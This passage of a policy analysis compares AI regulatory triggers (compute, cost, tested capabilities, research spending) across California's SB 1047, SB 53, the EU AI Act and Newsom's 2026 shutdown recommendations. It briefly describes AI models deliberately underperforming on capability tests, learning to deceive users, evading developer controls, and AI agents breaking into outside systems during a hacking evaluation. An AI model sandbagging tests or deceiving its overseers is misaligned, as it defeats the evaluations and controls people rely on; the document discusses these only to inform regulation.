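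An average also combines developers who discover a method with those who copy it. Some of the measured efficiency comes from distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer of the smaller model does save resources, but the saving depends on the work that went into the larger model.

### Which models exceed 10^26?

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. It gave an estimate above 10^26 for only two of them. Grok-3 was clearly above that level. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but labeled that estimate speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

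Several leading models fell below the threshold. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, Claude Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10^25 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25. It gave no figure for some others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two models may already have passed the threshold.

Developers often publish too little to calculate a model's compute directly. In such cases Epoch AI may infer it from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using such an estimate as evidence that compute predicts scores would be circular. For the four models below, Epoch AI instead based its figures or judgments on hardware, cost, related models or size. The capability scores come from Ho and colleagues.

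| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (speculative) | 2.26 |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 FLOP | 2.47 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet used perhaps 60% more compute than GPT-4 but scored 0.62 higher, more than a year's progress at the frontier by Ho and colleagues' measure. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than Claude Opus 4, which may have used over fifteen times as much compute. Part of the difference arose because o4-mini ran on its highest reasoning setting. But users could choose that setting, so a model below the threshold could still be more capable than one above it.

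Epoch AI's study of how many models will pass various compute thresholds concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models may pass 10^26 operations while some of the most capable stay below it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The strongest evidence against the compute threshold comes from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had helped establish the scaling laws six years earlier. He also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than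 compute to recent gains in capability.

This goes further than the DeepSeek case because it concerns models at the frontier, not a follower catching up. It also departs from the trend Heim and Koessler relied on in 2024, when the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If compute had grown at that rate for three years from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a leading model in March 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a thirteenth of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the trend describes only the largest runs and companies also release smaller models, but Kaplan's statement includes models that advanced the frontier.

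The figure also covers post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified this on X after Kaplan's article appeared. This matters because SB 1047 did not make clear whether a developer's own post-training counted toward the threshold, though these Claude models would have been exempt either way.

Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so some may have exceeded the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 operations, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If Nesov is right, the bill would still have covered the Claude models with the greatest hacking ability. But this is an outsider's guess, and Nesov's earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series now looks at least three times too high. The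 mistake shows how hard it would be for the public to tell which models such a law covers.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that applies the same methods with more compute can still expect a better model, so within one company in one year, the larger training run will usually produce the more capable model. A fixed threshold is much less informative for comparing companies that use different methods, or models trained years apart.

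### Compute that the count can miss

The amount of computing power used in initial training does not reflect the ability a model gains from post-training or from using more computing power while it works out an answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 show how large that gain can be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two had roughly the same loss after initial training but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successes. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

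This evidence concerns a different weakness from the one Anthropic disclosed. A broader count would include some of the compute used after initial training, but it would not cover a model whose entire training took less than 10^26 operations.

### How the cost threshold fares

The $100 million threshold could not have corrected these errors, because a model had to pass both tests.

A cost threshold alone would also have missed important models. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and cites similar comments from the company about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bill used market prices, which can differ from a company's own costs, but the two are consistent here. At $2 per H100-hour, Epoch AI's compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes to about $47 million.

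Whether GPT-4.5 exceeds SB 1047's $100 million threshold depends on the price of renting GPUs. Its estimated compute would cost about $89 million at $2 per H100-hour and about $122 million at $2.74.

For models above the compute threshold, the cost threshold has probably made little difference so far. At $2 per H100-hour, training Claude Opus 4 would cost about $208 million if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, and training Grok-3 about $640 million, both well above the cost threshold. Cost becomes the weaker test over time, because better algorithms reduce both the compute and the money needed to train a capable model, while cheaper computing reduces only the money.

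The cost threshold is better at protecting small companies than at identifying capable models, but it also exempts a large company that finds a way to train an equally capable model for $50 million. Computing costs give some indication of what a developer can afford, but they are an increasingly unreliable measure of what its model can do.

### A different gap from the one Newsom described

Newsom criticized SB 1047 for missing smaller, specialized models. The Claude models below the threshold are general-purpose models from a leading developer, and some were among the most capable available when they were released. Newsom did not suggest in his veto message that the bill would also miss models like these.

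The biological model Evo 2 was trained with about 2% of the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would have had to change fundamentally to include models like it. Some Claude models may have been much closer to the threshold, but others may not have been, since Anthropic said that many had used "considerably less" than that amount.

If Anthropic trained even one model above both thresholds, it would have been subject to the bill, including its whistleblower rules, unlike a startup that made only protein models. But Anthropic would not have had to write a protocol for a frontier model that fell below either threshold, or assess that model before release.

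Supporters of SB 1047 can answer Newsom by pointing out that general models have so far been more dangerous than specialized ones in areas such as hacking. But the models that fell below the threshold are also general models, so this answer does not address that gap.

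## Could the law have used a better trigger?

A developer can work out the compute and cost of a training run before it starts, unlike most other measures. A law that imposes duties before training needs such a trigger, because companies have to know in advance whether the duties apply to them. In his veto message, Newsom preferred to judge "the system's actual risks", but nobody can measure most of those until the system exists.

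*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, uses the term "determination time" for the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can determine training compute before the training run, but it gets test results only once it has a model and learns how the model affects society only after release.

Risk is hard to estimate even then. Heim and Koessler point out that there is little historical data and an enormous number of possible scenarios, so estimates depend heavily on expert judgment. They would use risk estimates to inform decisions about safeguards, but not to decide which models a law covers.

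*The LLM Mirage* (2026) comes closest to Newsom's view. It criticizes US policy for defining the frontier by training compute, cluster size and chip performance instead of by effects observed in real use. This is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but those effects appear even later than test results.

A good trigger must also cover dangerous models, exclude harmless ones and be hard to evade. The table gives rough ratings for SB 1047's trigger and six alternatives.

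| Trigger | Known before training? | Hard to evade? | Catches dangerous models? | Spares harmless models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds | Yes | Partly | Only some large ones | Mostly |
| Tested capabilities | No | Partly | Yes, where good tests exist | Yes |
| Predicted capabilities | Roughly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Place and purpose of use | Rarely | Partly | Poorly, for catastrophic harm | Poorly |
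| Developer's research spending | Yes | Mostly | Those of big developers | Spares small companies |
| Lower compute threshold for biology | Yes | No | Partly | Poorly |
| EU presumption with power to designate | Presumption yes, designation rarely | Partly | General models only | Partly |

### Tested capabilities

A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, such as finding flaws in software. The California Report describes this approach as suitable for a law against misuse, and compares it to the federal limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. However, AI developers have not agreed on how to measure dangerous abilities, as laboratories have for lead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their own danger thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so legislators would have no accepted standard to copy.

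Tests are also better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that longer tasks require a model to produce more text. A test that limits how much text the model can produce therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate the model's ability. A developer that wanted to stay outside the law could set a low limit or choose lenient tests. Heim and Koessler add that a company could design its model to do badly on the tests, or that a deceptive model might do so on its own.

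Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this trigger would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This is a strong objection to relying on test results alone, but it is much weaker if the law uses another trigger to decide who must run the tests.

They also suggest, cautiously, that a law might cover any developer with a model that clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. Such a law could apply before training, because a developer's existing model would bring its next training run under the law. This would work for companies that release several models a year, but it would miss a developer's first dangerous model.

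### Predicted capabilities

A clause in early drafts of SB 1047 covered smaller training runs if the resulting model was expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It would probably have covered the frontier Claude models of 2026 that used less than 10^26 operations. Legislators removed the clause to make the bill narrower and clearer, but it was the bill's best protection against becoming outdated as algorithms improved.

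Such predictions once looked practical because scaling laws let regulators infer roughly what a new model could do from the resources that went into it (Caputo, 2025). But Caputo saw growing evidence that developers were moving away from simply scaling up the initial training run, which would make those inferences less reliable.

One possible correction is "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods:

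effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date.

If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date counts as 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. But sixfold is an average for the field. A developer learns how efficient its own methods are by measuring the finished model, and the result depends on which test it uses. Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation for now, and called forecasts of capability highly unreliable.

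Predictions are easy to manipulate too. A company that wants to avoid the law can forecast a less capable model than it actually expects. A court could compare that forecast with what the company told its investors, but the training run might end before the dispute does.

### Place and purpose of use

Newsom's criteria, such as whether a system is deployed in a high-risk environment, depend on how people use the system. The developer of a general-purpose model usually does not know those uses before training, unlike the developer of a hospital's diagnostic model.

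Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most serious risks do not depend on how a model is used. For example, a model might learn during training to deceive people, and its users would be unlikely to notice.

A law based on use can also apply very broadly. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or services. The bill counted small steps towards a decision as decisions, so an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both a plan and an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A law like this would burden many harmless uses but would not cover a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack.

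Rules about use make more sense than rules about models for harms such as discrimination in lending, but the two can coexist. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the EU's law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Newsom's criteria could have supplemented SB 1047 in the same way, but could not have replaced it.

### The developer's research spending

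Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier AI companies rather than particular models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

A company knows its research budget before it trains a model, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A trigger based on total research spending also avoids disputes about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether the count should include a failed run that the developer restarts, or the computing that produced synthetic training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated work and abandoned branches would let developers hide substantial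 parts of the development process. Total spending includes all of this, however the company divides it between models.

A law that regulates the company can also cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a new training method from foreign spies, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to divide the research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms can claim to be at the frontier that a sham would be easy to spot. That is persuasive for the largest developers, but a company spending $900 million could stay below the trigger without dividing its research.

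The California Report is much less supportive of triggers based on the developer. It warns that measures such as headcount can miss important AI companies, which are often small by conventional standards, and can cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The $1 billion clause avoids covering those huge firms because it counts only spending on general AI, but it could still miss some important small companies. The report cites DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, though DeepSeek's total research spending was certainly higher than the published cost of its training runs.

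In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, commented on a draft of the report and agreed that compute thresholds combined with other measures were "at present" preferable to thresholds based on the developer. The case for a spending trigger has grown stronger since then, because leading developers have trained frontier models with less than 10^26 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for that situation, which is close to the one Newsom described.

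### A lower threshold for biology

SB 1047's drafters could have partly improved the trigger by borrowing Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, along with its general threshold.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the biological threshold made sense. Researchers have not firmly established scaling laws for specialized biological tools, and data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models. They also need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would affect many developers, including any university laboratory with $190,000 to spend on computing.

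A compute threshold would not separate the hazardous tools from the useful ones either. RAND and its partner identified the worrying tools by examining what each could do. A small tool that predicts how a virus might escape immunity could fall below 10^23 operations, while a much larger model for designing industrial enzymes would exceed that number.

The word "primarily" is another weakness, because a developer could add enough ordinary text to make biological sequences less than half of its training data. For a $5 million model, this would roughly double the computing bill, which a determined company could afford. Some developers might also mix text and sequences for legitimate reasons and fall outside the category unintentionally.

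The contents of the training data might be a better trigger. A developer knows before training whether its dataset includes data from viruses that infect humans, which Evo 2's developers deliberately left out. But outsiders would struggle to check this. The California Report notes that they may not even be able to observe how much data a developer used.

The order sensibly required only reporting at its biological threshold, since a laboratory can send the government a short notice with little effort. SB 1047 might have required the same laboratory to defend its model against foreign intelligence services, which could have ended the project.

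### A presumption that officials can adjust

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold as a starting point that either side can challenge. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as having "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

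The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Notification can come before training because developers reserve their computing power well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes. The developer may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities, so a developer will find it hard to make before it has something to test.

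The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as test results, training data and the number of users. It can also change the threshold without a new law. California's agency could have changed SB 1047's compute thresholds, but it could not have covered an individual model below them or exempted one above them that proved harmless.

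The lower threshold catches many frontier models that SB 1047 would have missed, but this advantage will not last. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take only 10^25 in about fifteen months, or in a little over two years at the slower rate estimated in 2024. The lower threshold also covers many more models, some of which may be harmless.

Even the power to designate would probably not cover the protein model, however dangerous it was. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and this model only designs proteins. Designation also depends largely on what a model can do or how many people use it, so it will usually come too late to impose duties before training.

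Discretion also has risks. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers cannot plan for criteria they have not seen, even though such decisions may resemble judgments of actual risk. The EU does publish its criteria, and a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

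The EU's approach is largely untested. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### What the governor's experts recommended

The California Report advises legislators to choose a trigger that fits the purpose of the law, then check when developers will know the result, how easily they can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it. It concludes that training compute "should not be used alone" and works best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention. It says that test results and effects on society are promising triggers, but that neither is ready for use without better tests and monitoring.

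The experts supported part of Newsom's veto message, agreeing that compute is a limited guide to risk and that the law must adapt. They went further than the bill's yearly updates, recommending that officials be able to replace the measures as well as change the numbers. They also noted that different types of model use vastly different amounts of compute, which is why SB 1047 would have missed biological models.

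But the experts rejected Newsom's view that a law must either regulate by cost and compute or evaluate actual risks. They would use compute to decide which models to examine, then use better evidence to decide what to do next. They did not recommend a separate threshold for the small, specialized models he had warned about, though he had asked them to study frontier models.

SB 1047 fell somewhat short of the report's advice. The bill combined compute with cost, but the report classes both as measures of what a developer puts into a model, so the cost test added little information about danger. The report describes the bill's trigger only as a $100 million cost threshold and leaves out the threshold of 10^26 operations. The report does not pass judgment on the bill, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the report endorses no specific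 legislation.

The experts' advice soon appeared in a bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft under which the attorney general would have updated the definition of a large developer. The draft favored simple definitions that developers could apply before training and outsiders could verify. If smaller developers posed a substantial risk, the attorney general would have had to propose a solution to the legislature.

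### Three models

The next table applies each trigger to three planned models. The general model uses 2 × 10^26 operations and costs $150 million. The frontier model comes from a leading developer and uses 5 × 10^25 operations, which cost about $95 million at the October 2026 transaction price. The biological model costs $5 million and comes from a startup.

| Trigger | $150 million general model | Frontier model below 10^26 | $5 million biological model |
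|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Tested capabilities | Covered after training, if dangerous | Covered after training, if dangerous | Covered after training, if a suitable test exists |
| Predicted capabilities | Probably covered | Probably covered | Uncertain |
| Place and purpose of use | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use |
| $1 billion in research spending | Depends on the developer | Covered | Missed |
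| 10^23 threshold for biology | Not relevant | Not relevant | Covered |
| EU presumption | Covered | Covered | Probably missed |

No single trigger reliably covers all three models before training. The spending trigger covers the frontier model, but it could miss the $150 million model if the developer was a new company with a budget of $400 million. It would also miss the startup's biological model. If a large AI company built the same biological model, a law that covered the company's activities as a whole could apply to it.

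### Two-step designs

A law does not have to use the same measure to find a project and to decide what its developer must do. Heim and Koessler proposed a design in two steps, which could work like this:

1. A developer whose planned compute or research spending is above a threshold notifies the state. It secures the project, prepares a way to shut the model down and writes a testing plan.
2. The developer tests the model during and after training. If the model shows no dangerous abilities, the developer can relax its precautions. If it does, the law requires stronger security and safeguards, and may restrict release.

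The precautions in the first step have to come before the evidence. Heim and Koessler accept this as long as the developer can drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

SB 1047 already worked partly in this way, but a developer whose model proved harmless still had to keep its protocol and undergo yearly audits. The February draft had let such a developer claim an exemption after testing the finished model. Legislators removed the exemption in June. They had good reason to stop developers from exempting models that did not exist yet, but they could have kept an exemption based on test results.

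The bill also could not cover a dangerous model that fell below either threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests instead using several triggers, any one of which would be enough to cover a model. One would concern general capability, and others specific areas of risk.

California could have combined the triggers by requiring a developer to prepare if it planned a run of more than 10^26 operations or spent more than $1 billion a year on general AI research. A developer training a biological model with more than 10^23 operations would only have had to notify the state, which could then have asked for tests if the model's purpose or data looked hazardous. The state would then have known about all three models in the table before training, and the heaviest duties would have fallen on the companies best able to bear them.

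This trigger would still have missed biological tools trained with fewer than 10^23 operations and capable general models trained with relatively few resources. The state would also have needed biologists to read the notices and decide which projects to test, and SB 1047 gave it no such staff.

A developer would also have to repeat its tests whenever it gave a model new tools or much more computing time to produce an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that using more computing after training can make the same model more capable, but that existing laws based on training compute place no duties on this use. It supports compute thresholds as an early screen but not as a complete system of regulation.

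Researchers have not agreed on the best combination. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk. It suggests that a trigger combining compute with test results might catch a larger number of dangerous models without burdening additional harmless ones. Legislators in 2024 had less evidence about such combinations, but the federal order's biological threshold and the EU's power to designate models already existed.

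## What has California required since the veto?

Newsom signed a successor to SB 1047, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down, and it imposes no duties before training begins.

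Newsom returned to the issue of AI shutdown in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. By early December he had 85 pages of recommendations, but California still had no law requiring a shutdown capability.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold, but SB 53 settles a question the earlier bill left open by counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run. The company in the earlier example, which used 8 × 10^25 operations on the initial run and 4 × 10^25 afterwards, would therefore have trained a frontier model under SB 53.

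Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law has no cost threshold.

A company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run, and changes in chip rental prices don't affect whether the law covers it. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building, since a new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train the largest model in the world without becoming a large frontier developer. It would still have to publish a short report when it released the model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen if the laboratory ignored these duties.

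SB 53 also applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs proteins therefore falls outside the law at any size. SB 1047 had no such limit and would have covered a protein model if it were large enough.

SB 53 addresses one of the complaints in the veto message, because a company that trains a very large model only to forecast the weather has no duties under it. The complaint that the law overlooks small, dangerous models applies to SB 53 at least as strongly as it did to SB 1047. A defender of Newsom could reply that a disclosure law promises the public less than a safety law and so creates less false security. That distinction is reasonable, but it supports lighter duties rather than a different threshold.

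The gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed also carried over into SB 53. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under the law, so SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases them.

SB 53 is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. A state agency could have changed SB 1047's compute thresholds by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature has to pass them. Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation must keep pace with the technology.

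### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | General-purpose, more than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Protocol that meets a standard of reasonable care | Framework that describes the developer's own approach |
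| Cybersecurity | Protections appropriate to the risk, including from sophisticated attackers | Framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| Shutdown | Capability to carry out a full shutdown | No requirement |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
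| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Industry lobbying narrowed the bill further before it passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

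SB 1047 and SB 53 both require developers to write a plan and follow it. But SB 1047's protocol had to be good enough to satisfy a duty of reasonable care, and a court could have found it inadequate. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must address, such as how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, and leaves the answers to the developer. A company could write that it will release a model with a known, serious risk if the commercial benefits are large enough. If it published that policy, followed it and described the risk honestly, it would comply with SB 53. Moses (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

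SB 53 treats cybersecurity the same way. A large developer must say how it protects unreleased model weights and do what it says, but weak security is lawful if the developer describes it accurately. Shutdown is not among the ten subjects, but a developer must explain how it responds to critical safety incidents. Many would presumably mention stopping the model, and they would then have to be able to stop it.

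The framework must also describe how the developer uses outside assessors, though a developer that rarely uses them can comply by saying so. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must summarize its risk assessments and state how much outside assessors were involved.

SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. SB 1047 would have banned dangerous internal use but would not have required these summaries.

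SB 53's definitions are also clearer than those in SB 1047, which didn't specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

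### When the duties begin

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 once it has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. The law therefore starts to apply to a first-time developer on the day training begins.

The company in the earlier example plans to start a $180 million run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 September. SB 1047 would have required it to have its security, shutdown capability and published protocol in place before starting. Under SB 53, if this is its first frontier model, it has no duties until the run starts. It then needs a framework if its revenue last year exceeded $500 million, though the law sets no deadline for publishing one. If its revenue was lower, it doesn't need a framework for this model unless its revenue later exceeds that amount.

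An established developer, however, should already have a framework when it starts a new training run, because the framework covers all its frontier models. At the companies most likely to train dangerous models, SB 53 therefore achieves part of what SB 1047's duties before training were meant to achieve. But the framework need not say much about the training run itself. It mostly has to cover how the company assesses a model's abilities, secures its weights, and decides whether to release it or use it widely inside the company.

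### Smaller fines that are easier to impose

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Under SB 1047, the company with the $180 million training run could have faced a penalty of up to $18 million for a first violation. At the rent assumed earlier, $1 million covers less than half a day of that run.

But SB 1047 allowed a fine only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 has no such condition, so the attorney general can fine a large developer for having no framework or for breaking its own. Failures of preparation rarely cause immediate harm, so SB 53's smaller fines may deter them more than SB 1047's larger ones, because the state can actually impose them. However, SB 53's enforcement section has no provision for injunctions, and a court's power to halt a training run would have been SB 1047's strongest remedy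 against a developer that had failed to prepare.

### What counts as an incident

The events of 2026 exposed a weakness in SB 53's reporting rules. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report if such an event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

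A near miss can still be reportable under SB 53 if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and must not have occurred in a test designed to provoke it. Whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face met these conditions is arguable, because OpenAI's models may not have deceived anyone and were taking part in a hacking evaluation at the time. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", and a reporting rule that might not cover such a case is too narrow.

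SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is the one Anthropic requested for SB 1047 but didn't get. It may be reasonable for a careful account of what went wrong, but a state that wants to help contain an incident needs to know much sooner.

### Learning from disclosure

The best argument for SB 53 is that it produces evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets developers, who know the most about their systems, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check.

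They also write that California should build on SB 53 by strengthening independent evaluation, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. They say early decisions about which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports will shape the law's results for years.

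One of the writers, Tino Cuéllar, was among the three experts Newsom appointed on the day of the veto and has since joined Anthropic. Because the group includes people with an interest in the approach succeeding, its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise. SB 53 also produces less evidence than it could, since it requires no reports on biological design tools or on frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

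Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have.

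### The executive order of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang's CalMatters article *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order asked for advice on a shutoff, mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside AI companies and wider incident reporting. It did not itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). State agencies had until 16 November to respond.

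Five days later Newsom named four advisers. Three are professors who study how to govern technology: Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study) and Rob Reich (Stanford). The fourth, Jason Goldman, is a former Google and Twitter executive. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), said the proposals under consideration included requiring companies to develop a "kill switch" for frontier models. The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required much the same.

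The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two laws Newsom had recently signed. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence.

Neither law requires developers to undergo audits, whereas SB 1047 would have required them every year. Moses explains that a developer that chooses an assessment under SB 813 can use it in court if it is later sued over harm from its AI, though the assessment does not decide the case. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but probably a stronger one if they expect to pass.

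### What the November report recommended

The Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November, after consulting the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent assessors would check compliance "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

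*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down a large system and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors, whom SB 1047 had already included, and to former employees. The deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, compared with 72 hours in SB 1047.

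On shutdown, the recommendations go well beyond the vetoed bill, which did not make developers demonstrate the capability or let officials order its use.

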